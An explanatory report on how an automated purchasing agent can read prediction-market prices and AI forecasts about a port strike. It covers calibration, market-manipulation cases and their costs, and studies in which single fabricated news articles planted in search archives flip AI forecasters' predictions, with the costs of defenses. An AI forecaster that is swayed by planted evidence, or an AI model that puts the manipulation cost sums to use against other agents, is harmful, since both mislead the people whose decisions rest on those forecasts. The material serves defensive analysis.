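Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on the highest temperature of the day in ten cities, using 8.5 million trades from December 2025 to July 2026. Six hours before the day's peak temperature, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents won about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. Contracts below 10 cents were overpriced by only about one point, and only a day or more ahead. Le's Kalshi data show a similar error. Three to six hours before settlement, weather contracts had a slope of 0.73, which means a price of 85 cents corresponded to a 78% chance of winning. In Cardozo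 and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, weather contracts bought at 90 cents or more were not overpriced on average. But that result covers a higher price range and combines all times before settlement, which could hide an error confined to the last few hours.

Qiu and Qiu then fitted a flexible correction to the earlier months and tested it on July's markets. The correction brought no clear improvement, because most prices were already close to right and only a small group had the error.

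### Questions that one person can answer

On Manifold, users can open markets about their own lives, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 6,150 of these markets with markets on outside events. The final prices of the personal markets averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of them settled as "Yes", a gap of 4.4 points. The gap was 0.9 points for outside events and 9.4 points for personal markets with final prices between 20% and 80%.

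These markets also show why an agent should not use a slope without its constant. The slope for personal markets was 1.20, which on its own would raise a price of 70% to 73%. But personal markets priced at 50% settled as "Yes" only 39% of the time, and no slope can correct that because the log-odds of 50% are zero. The correction also needs a constant of about −0.45, the log-odds of 39%. Using both the slope and the constant lowers the 70% price to 64%.

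Recalibration again helped little. A correction that Chen and colleagues fitted to markets settled before 2025 improved the Brier score of later ones by 1.5%, which could be chance. The prices' main weakness was poor discrimination. The person who opened the market knew most about the outcome, and that person's trades accounted for 38% of the price's total movement toward it, compared with 9% in markets on outside events. Nearly half of that 38% came in the last day. Manifold uses play money, and a market on a thesis is very different from one on a labor dispute, but a strike also depends on a few people who know far more than anyone else. Recalibration cannot add what union negotiators know if they do not trade or trade only at the last minute.

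### A procedure for reading a price

Suppose the purchasing agent finds a contract on the port strike that settles in five days, with a best bid of 31 cents and a best offer of 39.

1. Match the contract to the question. The agent reads the settlement rule and looks for cases where the contract would pay but the ship would not be delayed, or the reverse. A one-day walkout might count as a strike, and a lockout might not. If the agent thinks that one strike in ten would be too short to matter, and that nothing else could close the port, it should multiply the probability of a strike by 0.9. It should do this after correcting the price in step 3, because that correction comes from how contracts settled.

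2. Take the midpoint and the spread, which here are 35 cents and 8 cents. The best price for "No" should be 69 cents, so that buying both sides costs $1.08, a dollar plus the spread. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) recommends checks of this kind, along with comparing similar contracts on different exchanges. If the two sides do not add up, one of the quotes may be out of date. If another exchange has a different price, the agent should compare the wording before it concludes that either price is wrong.

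3. Correct for subject and time to settlement. Politics is arguably the closest of Le's subjects to a labor dispute, and the slope of about 1.3 from counting each trade once gives 31%. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 28%. To reach its 20% threshold from a prior estimate of 10%, the agent now has to put a weight of about 0.65 on the signal, up from 0.51 for the raw price.

4. Widen the range where the market is thin. A low reading combines the 31-cent bid with the steeper slope of 1.83, and a high reading takes the 39-cent offer without correction. After multiplying by 0.9, the agent has a range from 17% to 35%. If only a few dollars are on offer at the best prices, it should instead use the prices at which it could trade a meaningful sum, such as $1,000. If those are 24 and 45 cents, the range is 10% to 41%. The low end is then no higher than the agent's own estimate.

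The spread is no help on Manifold, where an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, sets the price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that such programs provide liquidity when there are few other traders, so a price is available even if hardly anyone has looked at the question. The agent should instead check how many people have traded. High volume is less reassuring than it seems, partly because some of it can be artificial. On Polymarket, cheap contracts lost the most in the markets with the most previous trading. The agent should therefore give a price less weight when trading is thin, but should not take heavy trading as proof that the price is calibrated.

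## How are market prices manipulated, and can an agent tell?

The pricing errors in the previous section are unintentional, but a manipulator chooses which market to distort and when, so a correction fitted to past prices offers little protection. Manipulators can trade to move the price, change the data used to settle the contract, give traders false evidence, or fake activity to make a market look busier.

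### Trading to move the price

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Fortune (2026) described one motive for pushing up a price: wealthy partisans who don't mind losing money could bid up their candidate's odds to sway opinion, raise funds or discourage the other side's voters. Politicians have long bet on themselves for similar reasons, according to Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*

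It is hard to prove that a trade was manipulative. In 2024 a French national bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and temporarily pushed up his odds. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) cites this trader as an example of a "whale", a trader with far more money than the others. But Trump won, so the bet moved the price toward the outcome. *Swiss Court Clears Bank Records in Paris Election Bets Probe* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Swiss court rejected an appeal against sending Paris prosecutors the records of four bank accounts for an inquiry into bets on a US election. It is unclear whether the inquiry concerns the same trader, and the ruling does not establish that anyone broke the law.

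### Changing the data that settle the contract

Polymarket's contracts on Paris's daily high temperature used to settle on readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Those readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6, 2026 and by 5°C on April 15, setting the day's high both times, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). One account bet $119 on the April 15 temperature and made $21,398 in profit, so it had paid about half a cent per contract. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) adds that the bet was 20 times the account's usual size and that no other nearby station recorded the jump.

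The French weather service filed a complaint with the airport police, and Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) found no sign that Polymarket had made anyone return their winnings. No news of an arrest or charge had appeared by early December 2026.

A track record based on official settlements cannot reveal this kind of tampering. The contract settled as if the day had been warm, so a price that rose beforehand looks accurate. The purchasing agent should therefore keep its own record of whether ports actually closed and compare it with how the contracts settled.

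Traders can sometimes change the data that settles a contract by trading. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin just before the close to lift its price to the starting level or higher. After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow (the imbalance between buying and selling) on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The rise was 3.9 times as large in windows where the outcome was still close to even. About a quarter of the price movement in those windows reversed within ten seconds, whereas a reaction to real news would have lasted.

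The researchers then selected the tenth of windows with the most unusual late order flow, about 1,600 in all. When that flow ran against a side priced at 90 cents or more, the favored side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. Part of this difference would appear even without manipulation, because any late burst of orders will overturn some results. But hedging is an unlikely explanation. When one side is almost certain to win, the contract's value hardly moves with Bitcoin's price, so the firms that sell it have little risk to offset.

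The study labels 821 accounts as manipulators, out of roughly 243,000 that traded the contract. They made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows over two months. But the researchers identified them by their profits in those same windows, so the profits are not direct evidence of intent.

Comparisons between settlement rules provide more convincing evidence. When a fifteen-minute version of the contract settled, late order flow rose by only about 7%, and the price did not reverse. In August 2026, after press coverage of the study, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, which soon covered the final 60 seconds. Pushing the price for ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. A group of 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in suspicious windows during the 79 days before the switch made $8,000 over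 the next 79. Accounts chosen for past profits usually do worse later, but rarely by this much. An agent should trust a contract less if it settles on a single reading taken at one place and time.

### False evidence and fake activity

In August 2026 the company Median Strategies published made-up election polls. One showed the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, nearly 12 points ahead of a challenger. Bass cited it in a post as a sign of momentum, then deleted the post after the hoax came out, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). Kalshi's price for a Bass victory rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes of the company's post, PBS Wisconsin reports, and about twenty Polymarket accounts bought thousands of contracts on her. Polymarket's price rose from 61 cents the day before the poll to a peak of 70, according to The American Prospect, though other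 news may explain some of that rise.

Another of the fake polls gave a Wisconsin candidate a 23-point lead in a primary that she later lost by half a point. The poll did not noticeably move the markets.

The company may not have been trying to rig markets. The 21-year-old behind it called the polls "a short-term social experiment" and denied seeking profit, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026). PBS reports that the company's website had claimed nobody involved held a position in any related market. The American Prospect found no obvious large purchase followed by a sale, but anonymous accounts make such a pattern easy to hide. Whatever the motive, an agent that updates on both the poll and the price counts the same false evidence twice.

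Wash trading means trading with oneself, usually through several accounts. It need not move the price, but it inflates the volume that people take as a sign of a healthy market. Allen Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that it made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years, peaking at nearly 60% in December 2024. They looked for groups of accounts that traded mostly with one another and soon closed their positions. The accounts are anonymous, so the researchers could only infer that they shared an owner. If an agent gives more weight to busier markets, anyone could use wash trading to raise the weight it gives a market, for little more than the trading fees.

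### How long distortions last

The evidence on persistence comes from very different settings:

| Setting | Push | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory markets | Some participants had a reason to distort the price | Prices stayed as accurate as without them |
| Racetrack betting | Large bets, canceled after about 12 minutes | The effect vanished within about 20 minutes |
| 817 play-money markets on Manifold | 5 percentage points up or down | 75% of the effect remained after a week, 69% after 30 days and 56% after 60 days |
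| 110 real-money markets on Manifold | 4 percentage points up or down | The effect shrank but was still visible after six days |
| Simulated market with 100 bettors and one whale | The whale overvalues the contract by 10 points | Meaningful errors appeared once the whale held about 40% of the money |

In laboratory markets run by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, the other traders expected manipulators to place biased orders and discounted those orders, as Dai and colleagues recount. In a later model by Hanson and Oprea, manipulators lose money to better-informed traders. This gives traders more reason to become informed, so prices can end up more accurate than they would have been without manipulation.

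Rasooly and Rozzi object that traders in laboratory experiments are typically students who answer abstract questions, such as how many balls of a given color are in an urn. In their own experiment on Manifold, they bought "Yes" in a random third of markets, bought "No" in another third and left the rest alone. The random assignment matters because studies of historical manipulation can only guess what the price would have been without the manipulation.

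They attribute the persistence to how traders learn from prices. A trader who sees a strike priced at 20% instead of 15% may conclude that others know something, and so sell less than is needed to undo the push. Consistent with this, distortions faded faster when Metaculus had the same question, which gave traders another estimate. In those markets 47% of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere, though chance could plausibly explain the difference. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% disappeared.

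These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders when the experiment began, and the pushes were small enough to look plausible. The experiment did not test very large pushes, which Rasooly and Rozzi suspect traders would not believe. It also did not test markets with far more money, where even a four-point push might last longer because undoing it is expensive and other traders may assume that such a costly bet is well informed.

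The 40% threshold in the simulation by Smart and colleagues is less reassuring than it sounds. They show that the price settles at an average of what the whale and the other traders think, weighted by money:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's own error

A whale with 40% of the money that overvalues the contract by 10 points therefore moves the price by 4 points. A trader who wants to mislead others can bid as if they overvalued it by much more. If the true chance of a strike is 15% and the manipulator bids as if it were 95%, they can hold the price at 20% with about 6% of the money, or at 35% with 25% of the money, provided they keep bidding with the same share.

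Well-informed bettors in the simulation profited from the whale, as Hanson and Oprea would predict. But the number of bettors was fixed, so the simulation could not test whether such profits attract new ones. Moderate copying of the market price hardly slowed recovery from a whale's push, but complete copying slowed it and made the price swing back and forth. The simulated bettors also received fresh, mostly accurate information in every round. Few people who trade on a port strike get that, so the slow recovery on Manifold is probably a better guide for the purchasing agent.

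### Warning signs an agent can compute

If one exchange prices a strike at 35 cents and another at 15, and differences in contract wording, old quotes and fees don't explain the gap, somebody may have moved one of the prices. Agreement between exchanges does little to rule out manipulation, because false evidence reaches traders on every exchange. After the fake Los Angeles poll, for example, the price rose on both Kalshi and Polymarket.

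The prices of linked contracts can also be inconsistent. A strike by Friday cannot be more likely than a strike by the end of the month, so if the Friday contract trades at 35 cents and the end-of-month contract at 20, at least one price is wrong. A manipulator who moves one contract and neglects the other can cause this inconsistency, but so can an honest trader in a hurry or a stale price.

A large price move in a market with little depth is easy to detect but very common. Rasooly and Rozzi spent an average of $15.72, and never more than $175, to move a price by four points in the real-money Manifold markets. An agent that treated such moves as a sign of manipulation would flag almost any serious trade in markets like these. The move is stronger evidence when the trade behind it is unusual for that market. In the Los Angeles market, for example, where a typical trade was under $10, someone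 placed a $6,000 bet around the time of the fake poll.

Quick reversal was useful in the Bitcoin study because the researchers could examine thousands of windows and measure prices every few seconds. It helps much less in a slow market. On Manifold, a five-point push lost only about 1.3 points in a week, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary movement. The purchasing agent's ship may dock before a reversal is obvious.

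Timing is another weak sign. A carrier that wants shippers to reroute would push the price shortly before they have to decide, but that is also when wage talks end and real news arrives. In the Bitcoin study, 44% of the suspicious windows fell on weekends, compared with 27% of normal ones. By Bayes' rule, a weekend multiplies the odds of manipulation by only about 1.6.

### Insiders and false alarms

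An insider who buys on private knowledge can set off any of these alarms, and suspected cases are common. Halvorsen (2026), in *Ballon d'Or organizer files complaint over Polymarket bets*, reports that 12 accounts made about $200,000 by naming the exact top five in the 2026 football award. Euronews' *Trump teleprompter operator suspended over speech betting allegations* (2026) describes another case of suspected trading on advance knowledge. Such trading may be unfair or illegal, but it moves the price closer to the truth if the trader knows the outcome, so an agent that ignores every suspicious price will ignore some of the prices based on the best information.

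Some insiders have inside information about the next price movement but not about the outcome. A campaign staffer quoted in Michigan Public's *Campaign staffers tell NPR they make 'thousands' betting on their own candidates* (2026) had heard of an unreleased poll that put the staffer's candidate well ahead. The staffer doubted the poll but bought contracts because they expected its release to raise the price, which it did. The purchase was evidence that a favorable poll existed, but not that the poll was accurate.

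To estimate how often an alarm would be false, suppose that 1,000 thin markets on port strikes each jump from about 15 to 35 cents in a day. The agent's alarm goes off if the jump happened on little depth and has no public explanation. Nobody knows how common the different causes are, so the figures here are assumptions. Manipulators cause 2% of the jumps, insiders who know something about the outcome cause 8%, and ordinary trading causes the rest. The alarm goes off for 80% of the manipulators' jumps, 60% of the insiders' and 10% of the ordinary ones.

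| Cause of the jump | Jumps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 20 | 16 |
| Insider trading | 80 | 48 |
| Ordinary trading | 900 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 154 |

Only 16 of the 154 alarms, about 10%, come from manipulation. The agent could add a second test, such as whether the price on another exchange stayed the same. If three quarters of the 16 manipulators' jumps pass that test, along with half of the insiders' and a fifth of the ordinary ones, 54 alarms are left. Of these, 12 (22%) come from manipulators and 24 from insiders, so an alarm is still twice as likely to come from an insider as from a manipulator.

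The alarm can be a reason to raise the estimate. Suppose that strikes follow 15% of the jumps caused by manipulators, 60% of those caused by insiders and 25% of ordinary ones. Strikes then follow about 35% of the 154 jumps that set off the first alarm and about 26% of the other 846, so an agent that discounted the suspicious jumps would be adjusting in the wrong direction. If manipulators instead caused 8% of the jumps and insiders 2%, the alarm would make almost no difference, because strikes would follow 24% of jumps with an alarm and 25% of those without one. The right response therefore depends on whether manipulators or insiders are more common in that kind of market, which an agent cannot determine from the warning signs alone.

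### What a push costs and who gains from it

An agent can estimate how likely manipulation is by comparing its cost with what somebody could gain from it. On an exchange with an order book, the cost depends on the offers between the old price and the new one. On Manifold, the cost can be calculated exactly because an automated market maker sets the price by a fixed rule. Rasooly and Rozzi explain that the program holds a stock of "Yes" and "No" contracts and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. The price of "Yes" is the number of "No" contracts divided by the total number of contracts.

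Suppose a real-money market with this rule holds 2,381 "Yes" and 420 "No" contracts, which gives a price of 15 cents, and that the true chance of a strike is also 15%. If a manipulator spends $80, the program creates 80 more of each contract, then gives the manipulator "Yes" contracts until the product of the two counts returns to its old value. The manipulator gets 460 contracts, and the price rises to 20 cents. Those contracts are worth $69 on average, so the manipulator loses an average of $11.

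That is enough to mislead an agent that reroutes as soon as the price passes 20 cents. If the purchasing agent instead moves halfway from its own estimate of 10% to the market price in log-odds, it reroutes only when the price passes 36 cents. The manipulator then has to spend $330 on contracts worth $207, for an expected cost of $123, about eleven times the cost of misleading an agent that uses the market price alone.

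Even $123 is much less than a manipulator could gain from changing the decision. If the carrier on the alternative route keeps a quarter of the $40,000 as profit, it earns $10,000 from one rerouted shipment. The market would need to hold about 80 times as many contracts before the push cost more than that. If twenty shippers used agents with the same rule and similar estimates, it would need about 1,600 times as many.

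The real cost could be even lower, because the manipulator can sell the contracts back for what they cost, apart from fees, if nobody else trades before the agent acts. If informed traders respond, the manipulator has to keep buying to hold the price up and loses more each time. The cost therefore depends on whether informed traders are watching the market, and an agent can't tell that from trading volume inflated by wash trading.

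The agent can make a push more expensive without detecting it by using the average price over the past week instead of the latest price, much as Polymarket did with Bitcoin over 60 seconds. If the price goes from 15 to 35 cents for one day, the weekly average rises only to 17.9. The price has to stay at 35 cents for a second day before the average passes 20. But real news also takes longer to show up in the average. If the wage talks collapsed yesterday, the agent needs to learn that from the news, because most of the prices in the average will be from before the collapse.

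## How reliable are the probabilities that AI models produce?

When a market on a port strike is too thinly traded to trust, or doesn't exist, the purchasing agent can ask an AI model, which will always give a number. But people use "confidence" for three different numbers that a model can produce, and only one of them is meant as the probability of a strike.

### Three numbers called confidence

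A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, often a word or part of one, and computes a probability for every possible next token. These token probabilities are easy to mistake for the probabilities of events. If a model is asked how likely a strike is and writes "35%", the token probability of those digits measures how likely the model was to pick that figure, not how likely a strike is. If the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning has usually determined the answer already. When asked whether there will be a strike, a model that has just written a paragraph on why the wage talks will succeed may give "No" a token probability of 99%.

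Stated confidence is the probability a model writes when asked for one. It is a direct answer to the agent's question, but the agent still has to check it against outcomes.

The third number is the share of repeated runs that agree. In the earlier example of seven "yes" answers in twenty runs, the long-run share could plausibly be between 18% and 57%. More runs would narrow that range, but the share still wouldn't be the probability of a strike. A model that consistently estimates a 35% chance of a strike, and has to answer yes or no, should answer "no" every time, because "no" is more likely. All the runs would then agree on an answer that has a 65% chance of being right.

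### What training does to them

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "no" comes next 65% of the time in some context, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "no" a probability of exactly 65%, so pretraining favors calibrated token probabilities.

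Post-training instead rewards answers that raters like or that prove correct. Suppose "no" is correct 65% of the time, and a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing. Always answering "no" earns 0.65 points on average, while answering "no" 65% of the time earns 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. The reward therefore pushes both the token probability of "no" and the agreement between runs toward 100%, even though "no" is correct only 65% of the time.

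In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between token probabilities and accuracy on a multiple-choice exam was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points after it. Begin and colleagues found that preference optimization makes copies of a model more likely to err together, so agreement between runs also becomes weaker evidence. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that longer reasoning can also worsen calibration and a 2026 finding that tool use can distort confidence.

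Access to news can make a model's probabilities less reliable. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, gave 500 settled ForecastBench questions to forecasters built on small open models. Only 15% of the questions had settled as "yes". One model's forecasts averaged 33% without news and 49% when it could search a news archive. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.18 to 0.34. The model got slightly better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, so the articles did contain useful information. But it seemed to take almost any coverage of an event as a sign that it would happen. Filtering articles more strictly and adding a prompt about base rates lowered the average forecast to 39% and the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.184, which was still worse than the 0.127 a forecaster would have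 scored by answering 15% every time.

Much larger models do better than this, and a steady upward bias is the easiest kind to correct. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winners of its forecasting contests for bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme predictions. A good AI forecasting service has therefore usually corrected its probabilities in several ways before publishing them, and they can be much better calibrated than the underlying model's raw estimates.

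Another approach is to ask models to bet. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether other models would solve mathematics and logic problems, and stake play money on each prediction at even odds. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right 168 times out of 170, and bets of 1,000 coins or fewer were right 74% of the time. The stakes helped to rank predictions by reliability, but they need recalibration as well, because even the predictions with tiny stakes were right far more often than a coin toss. Predicting whether a model can solve an equation is also far easier than predicting whether a union will strike.

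### AI forecasters against expert humans

The best AI systems now match expert human forecasters on the main live tests. On ForecastBench, they caught up during 2026. In April, superforecasters still led on questions taken from prediction platforms, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI system, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation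 that becomes less reliable with time.

On the platform questions, the AI systems receive the market price along with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared ForecastBench's entrants with that price. The benchmark had tested 527 forecasters by August 11, and 442 of those with enough settled questions scored worse than the price they were given. None beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A system that copies a good price will look accurate, but its forecasts are of no use to an agent that already has the price.

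Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots, which makes its contests a better test of independent skill, although a bot that searches the web may still find market prices. On 99 questions in early 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten leading bots with those of ten professionals. The bots finished 1.25 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier they had been 20 points behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in another Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August, including first. De Neufville was working with one of the companies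 that had entered.

Live results deserve more trust than tests on settled questions, because a search can turn up the outcome. The AIA Forecaster's earlier match with superforecasters, 0.108 against 0.111, came from settled questions in two past rounds of ForecastBench. Its live test covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus, as *AI forecasting in 2026* points out.

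An agent should also check which system earned the good record. The team of ten leading bots nearly tied with the professionals in the summer, but all 274 bots combined scored 12 points below them. The top entrants are mostly specialized systems that run several searches and models for each question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems. Alexander also lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. The purchasing agent may well need one, such as the chance of a strike if the union rejects Friday's offer.

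### When a model beats the market

Lee and colleagues tested ten leading models of late 2025 on 150 Kalshi markets. Each model forecast every market at five points in its life, from just after opening to just before closing, once with web search and once without. The models never saw the price. To compare them with the market, the researchers used a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

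A positive score means the model beat the market price at that moment. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.5 with search, scored +0.17 just after the market opened, −0.14 halfway through and −0.83 just before it closed. Four of the ten models beat the market at the start and none did at the end. Early prices often reflect few traders, which probably leaves more public information for a model to find.

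The price itself was an even better guide to when a model could help.

| Market price | Price observations | Models that beat the market | Best model's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 cents | 129 | 7 of 10 | +0.30 |
| 30 to 40 or 60 to 70 cents | 100 | 2 of 10 | +0.08 |
| 10 to 30 or 70 to 90 cents | 267 | None | −0.19 |
| Below 10 or above 90 cents | 254 | None | −0.69 |

The losses in the last row are smaller than they look. A calibrated market at 5 cents has an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048, so a skill of −0.69 would mean a score of 0.080, about 0.03 worse than the market's. At 50 cents the market's expected score is 0.25, so a skill of +0.30 would be an improvement of 0.075.

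The port-strike market at 35 cents falls in the second row, where most models were less accurate than the market. When Claude disagreed with prices in that row by more than 20 points, as an agent that estimates 10% would here, its side was right in 34 of 52 cases, or 65%. That rate is weak evidence by itself, because a calibrated 35-cent market also settles as "No" 65% of the time. Claude's skill of +0.17 on those cases is better evidence that its disagreements were informative. On toss-ups, Claude's side was right in 55 of 68 such disagreements.

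When Claude's forecast differed by more than 20 points from a market price below 10 cents or above 90 cents, Claude's side won only 16 of 81 cases, and its forecasts scored far worse than the market's. But a forecast can differ that much from such a price only by giving the unlikely outcome a higher probability than the market does. Claude's side therefore had less than a 10% chance each time according to the market price, which implies at most eight wins in 81 cases, half the number it got. An agent that sees such a disagreement should probably move its estimate some way from the market price toward the model's forecast, though nowhere near the whole way. The evidence is thin, since one market can supply up to five of the 81 cases, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals for any of these results.

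Web search improved every model's overall score but made it worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. Search did worst in politics, where it hurt seven of the ten models and moved GPT-5.2 from almost level with the market (−0.005) to well below it (−0.48). If labor disputes resemble politics, a forecast made with search may not be better than one made without it.

### What one false article can do

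Search also exposes a forecaster to planted evidence. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how much a single fabricated news story could change the forecasts of five current models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. They used private copies of news archives, so nothing false reached the public. In one set of tests, they put the story directly into the material the model read. Of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, 82% switched to the story's side on 183 questions about share prices, and 74% switched on 308 questions from prediction platforms and economic data. Within the second group, the rate was 88% for politics and 51% for sports.

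Two comparisons show that the false claim caused most of this. Rerunning the stock forecasts with no new article reversed 17% of them by chance. On the platform questions, the fabricated article moved 52% of the forecasts across 50%, while a genuine new article in the same position moved 17%. The purchasing agent is more exposed than these figures suggest, because its threshold is 20%, and a false story can push a forecast from 10% past 20% without getting near 50%.

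In practice, the story can affect a forecast only if the forecaster finds it. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions and let them do their own searches. On stock questions, the AIA system found the story in 88% of runs and the Grok system in 90%, compared with 17% for a forecaster that searched only once. The large systems run many differently worded searches, so they are good at finding relevant news, whether true or false. On politics questions, adding the story to the archive reversed 63% of the AIA system's forecasts that had opposed it, and 74% of the Grok system's. Each archive held only a few thousand passages, so a single story would probably be harder to find on the open web.

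The models could not reliably distinguish false stories from genuine ones. When Zhang and Stadie showed them one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the false passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. If one article in a hundred were false, only about 2% of the articles flagged at those rates would be false. Real news from after a model's training is as unfamiliar to it as invented news. In the AIA system, a supervising model reviews the other agents' forecasts. In 29% of the affected runs, it noted that the story had only one source or was missing from other coverage. But it can replace the average forecast only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

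Models can also give confident forecasts when the evidence conflicts. After they read two false stories that pointed in opposite directions, the share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% to 31%. The models mentioned the conflict in 83% of their 614 written explanations but did not hedge on the direction in any of them.

Average accuracy on the stock questions barely changed, from 48% to 52%. It fell from 50% to 15% when the story pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. These effects largely canceled out, which is one reason accuracy is a poor warning sign.

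Lu and Zhang found what looks like the opposite. With five fabricated articles in the archive for each question, the Brier score of their better-calibrated forecaster worsened from 0.18 to 0.37. The results differ because these articles were written to contradict the forecaster's original view, which was usually right. When all the articles supported "no" instead, the score improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177, because 85% of the questions settled as "no". Five balanced articles on the same topic also worsened the score, to 0.23, so false claims didn't cause all of the damage.

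The better-calibrated forecaster was slightly easier to mislead with fabricated articles. Its stricter filter kept only the most relevant articles, and the fabricated ones passed more easily than real news because they were written for the question. On average, they made up 3.7 of the 5 articles it kept, compared with 4.1 of 10 for the less strict version. Good calibration in the absence of planted news is therefore no evidence that a forecaster can resist it.

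Publisher labels made almost no difference. Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles with the names of major news agencies, obscure sites and the archive's most common outlets, and the forecasts of the less strict version moved by 21 or 22 percentage points each time. An experienced reader would discount a strike report from an unknown site, but these models did not. They are small models, and a larger one might be more sensitive to the source.

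### What the defenses cost

Both studies tested ways to protect a forecaster and also measured the effects of these protections when nobody was planting anything. In the table, a "reversed" forecast is one that crossed the midpoint to the side the false articles supported.

| Defense | Study | Reversed without it | Reversed with it | Effect on clean days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model drops passages it judges to be fabricated | Zhang and Stadie | 74% | 23% | 27% of decisions change (18% in a plain re-run) |
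| Eight runs each read a separate part of the archive, and the system reports the median | Zhang and Stadie | 82% | 14% | 21% of decisions change (9% in a plain re-run) |
| Only the 2,000 most common publishers count | Lu and Zhang | 74% | 14% | Almost none |
| One forecast per article, then the median | Lu and Zhang | 74% | 52% | Brier score improves from 0.250 to 0.222 |

Most of the remaining reversals in the first three rows are ordinary variation between runs. But each defense has a weakness. The publisher list failed completely when the articles carried a false label from an approved outlet. The medians failed once fabricated articles reached enough of the separate forecasts. The filter caught almost every invented story but missed 65% of genuine articles with one altered fact. Lu and Zhang also tried removing text that a language model finds unusually predictable, a common trait of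 machine writing. This removed every fabricated article and 5% of the real ones, but most fabricated articles got through after a small change in how they were generated.

The filter's errors matter most to an agent that needs recent news. It removed 34% of genuine passages and 47% of fresh genuine articles, so it would have about an even chance of removing a true report that the wage talks collapsed last night. Neither of Zhang and Stadie's defenses measurably reduced accuracy on clean days, but the forecasts changed more often than chance would explain.

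When Zhang and Stadie combined their two defenses, reversals stayed at about the chance level against four planted articles, whether invented or altered. Sixteen altered copies raised reversals to 18%, twice that level. On days without planted articles, the combined defense changed 29% of decisions, discarded 39% of the genuine passages and needed 48 model calls per forecast instead of one. It also works only for someone who controls the archive, because it requires dividing the sources into eight parts, which nobody can do with the open web.

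### What to ask for along with the number

Suppose the forecasting service that gave the strike a 15% chance last week now gives it 45%. The purchasing agent should ask for the articles behind the change, and for a second forecast that leaves out the most influential one. If the forecast drops back to 15% without a report that union members rejected the latest offer, the decision depends on whether that report is true. If q is the probability that it is true, the agent's estimate is 15% + q × 30 points, which passes the 20% threshold for rerouting when q exceeds one in six. Even a fairly doubtful report can therefore justify rerouting, and confirming it with the union or the port is far more useful than getting another forecast based on the same article.

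The agent also needs to know where each piece of evidence came from. A publisher's name in an article doesn't prove that the publisher produced it, so the agent should look for the report on the publisher's own site or in a feed whose origin it can verify. It should also trace repeated stories to their first source to avoid counting one report several times. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that discounts events with a single source, though nobody has measured how much genuine early news it would discount.

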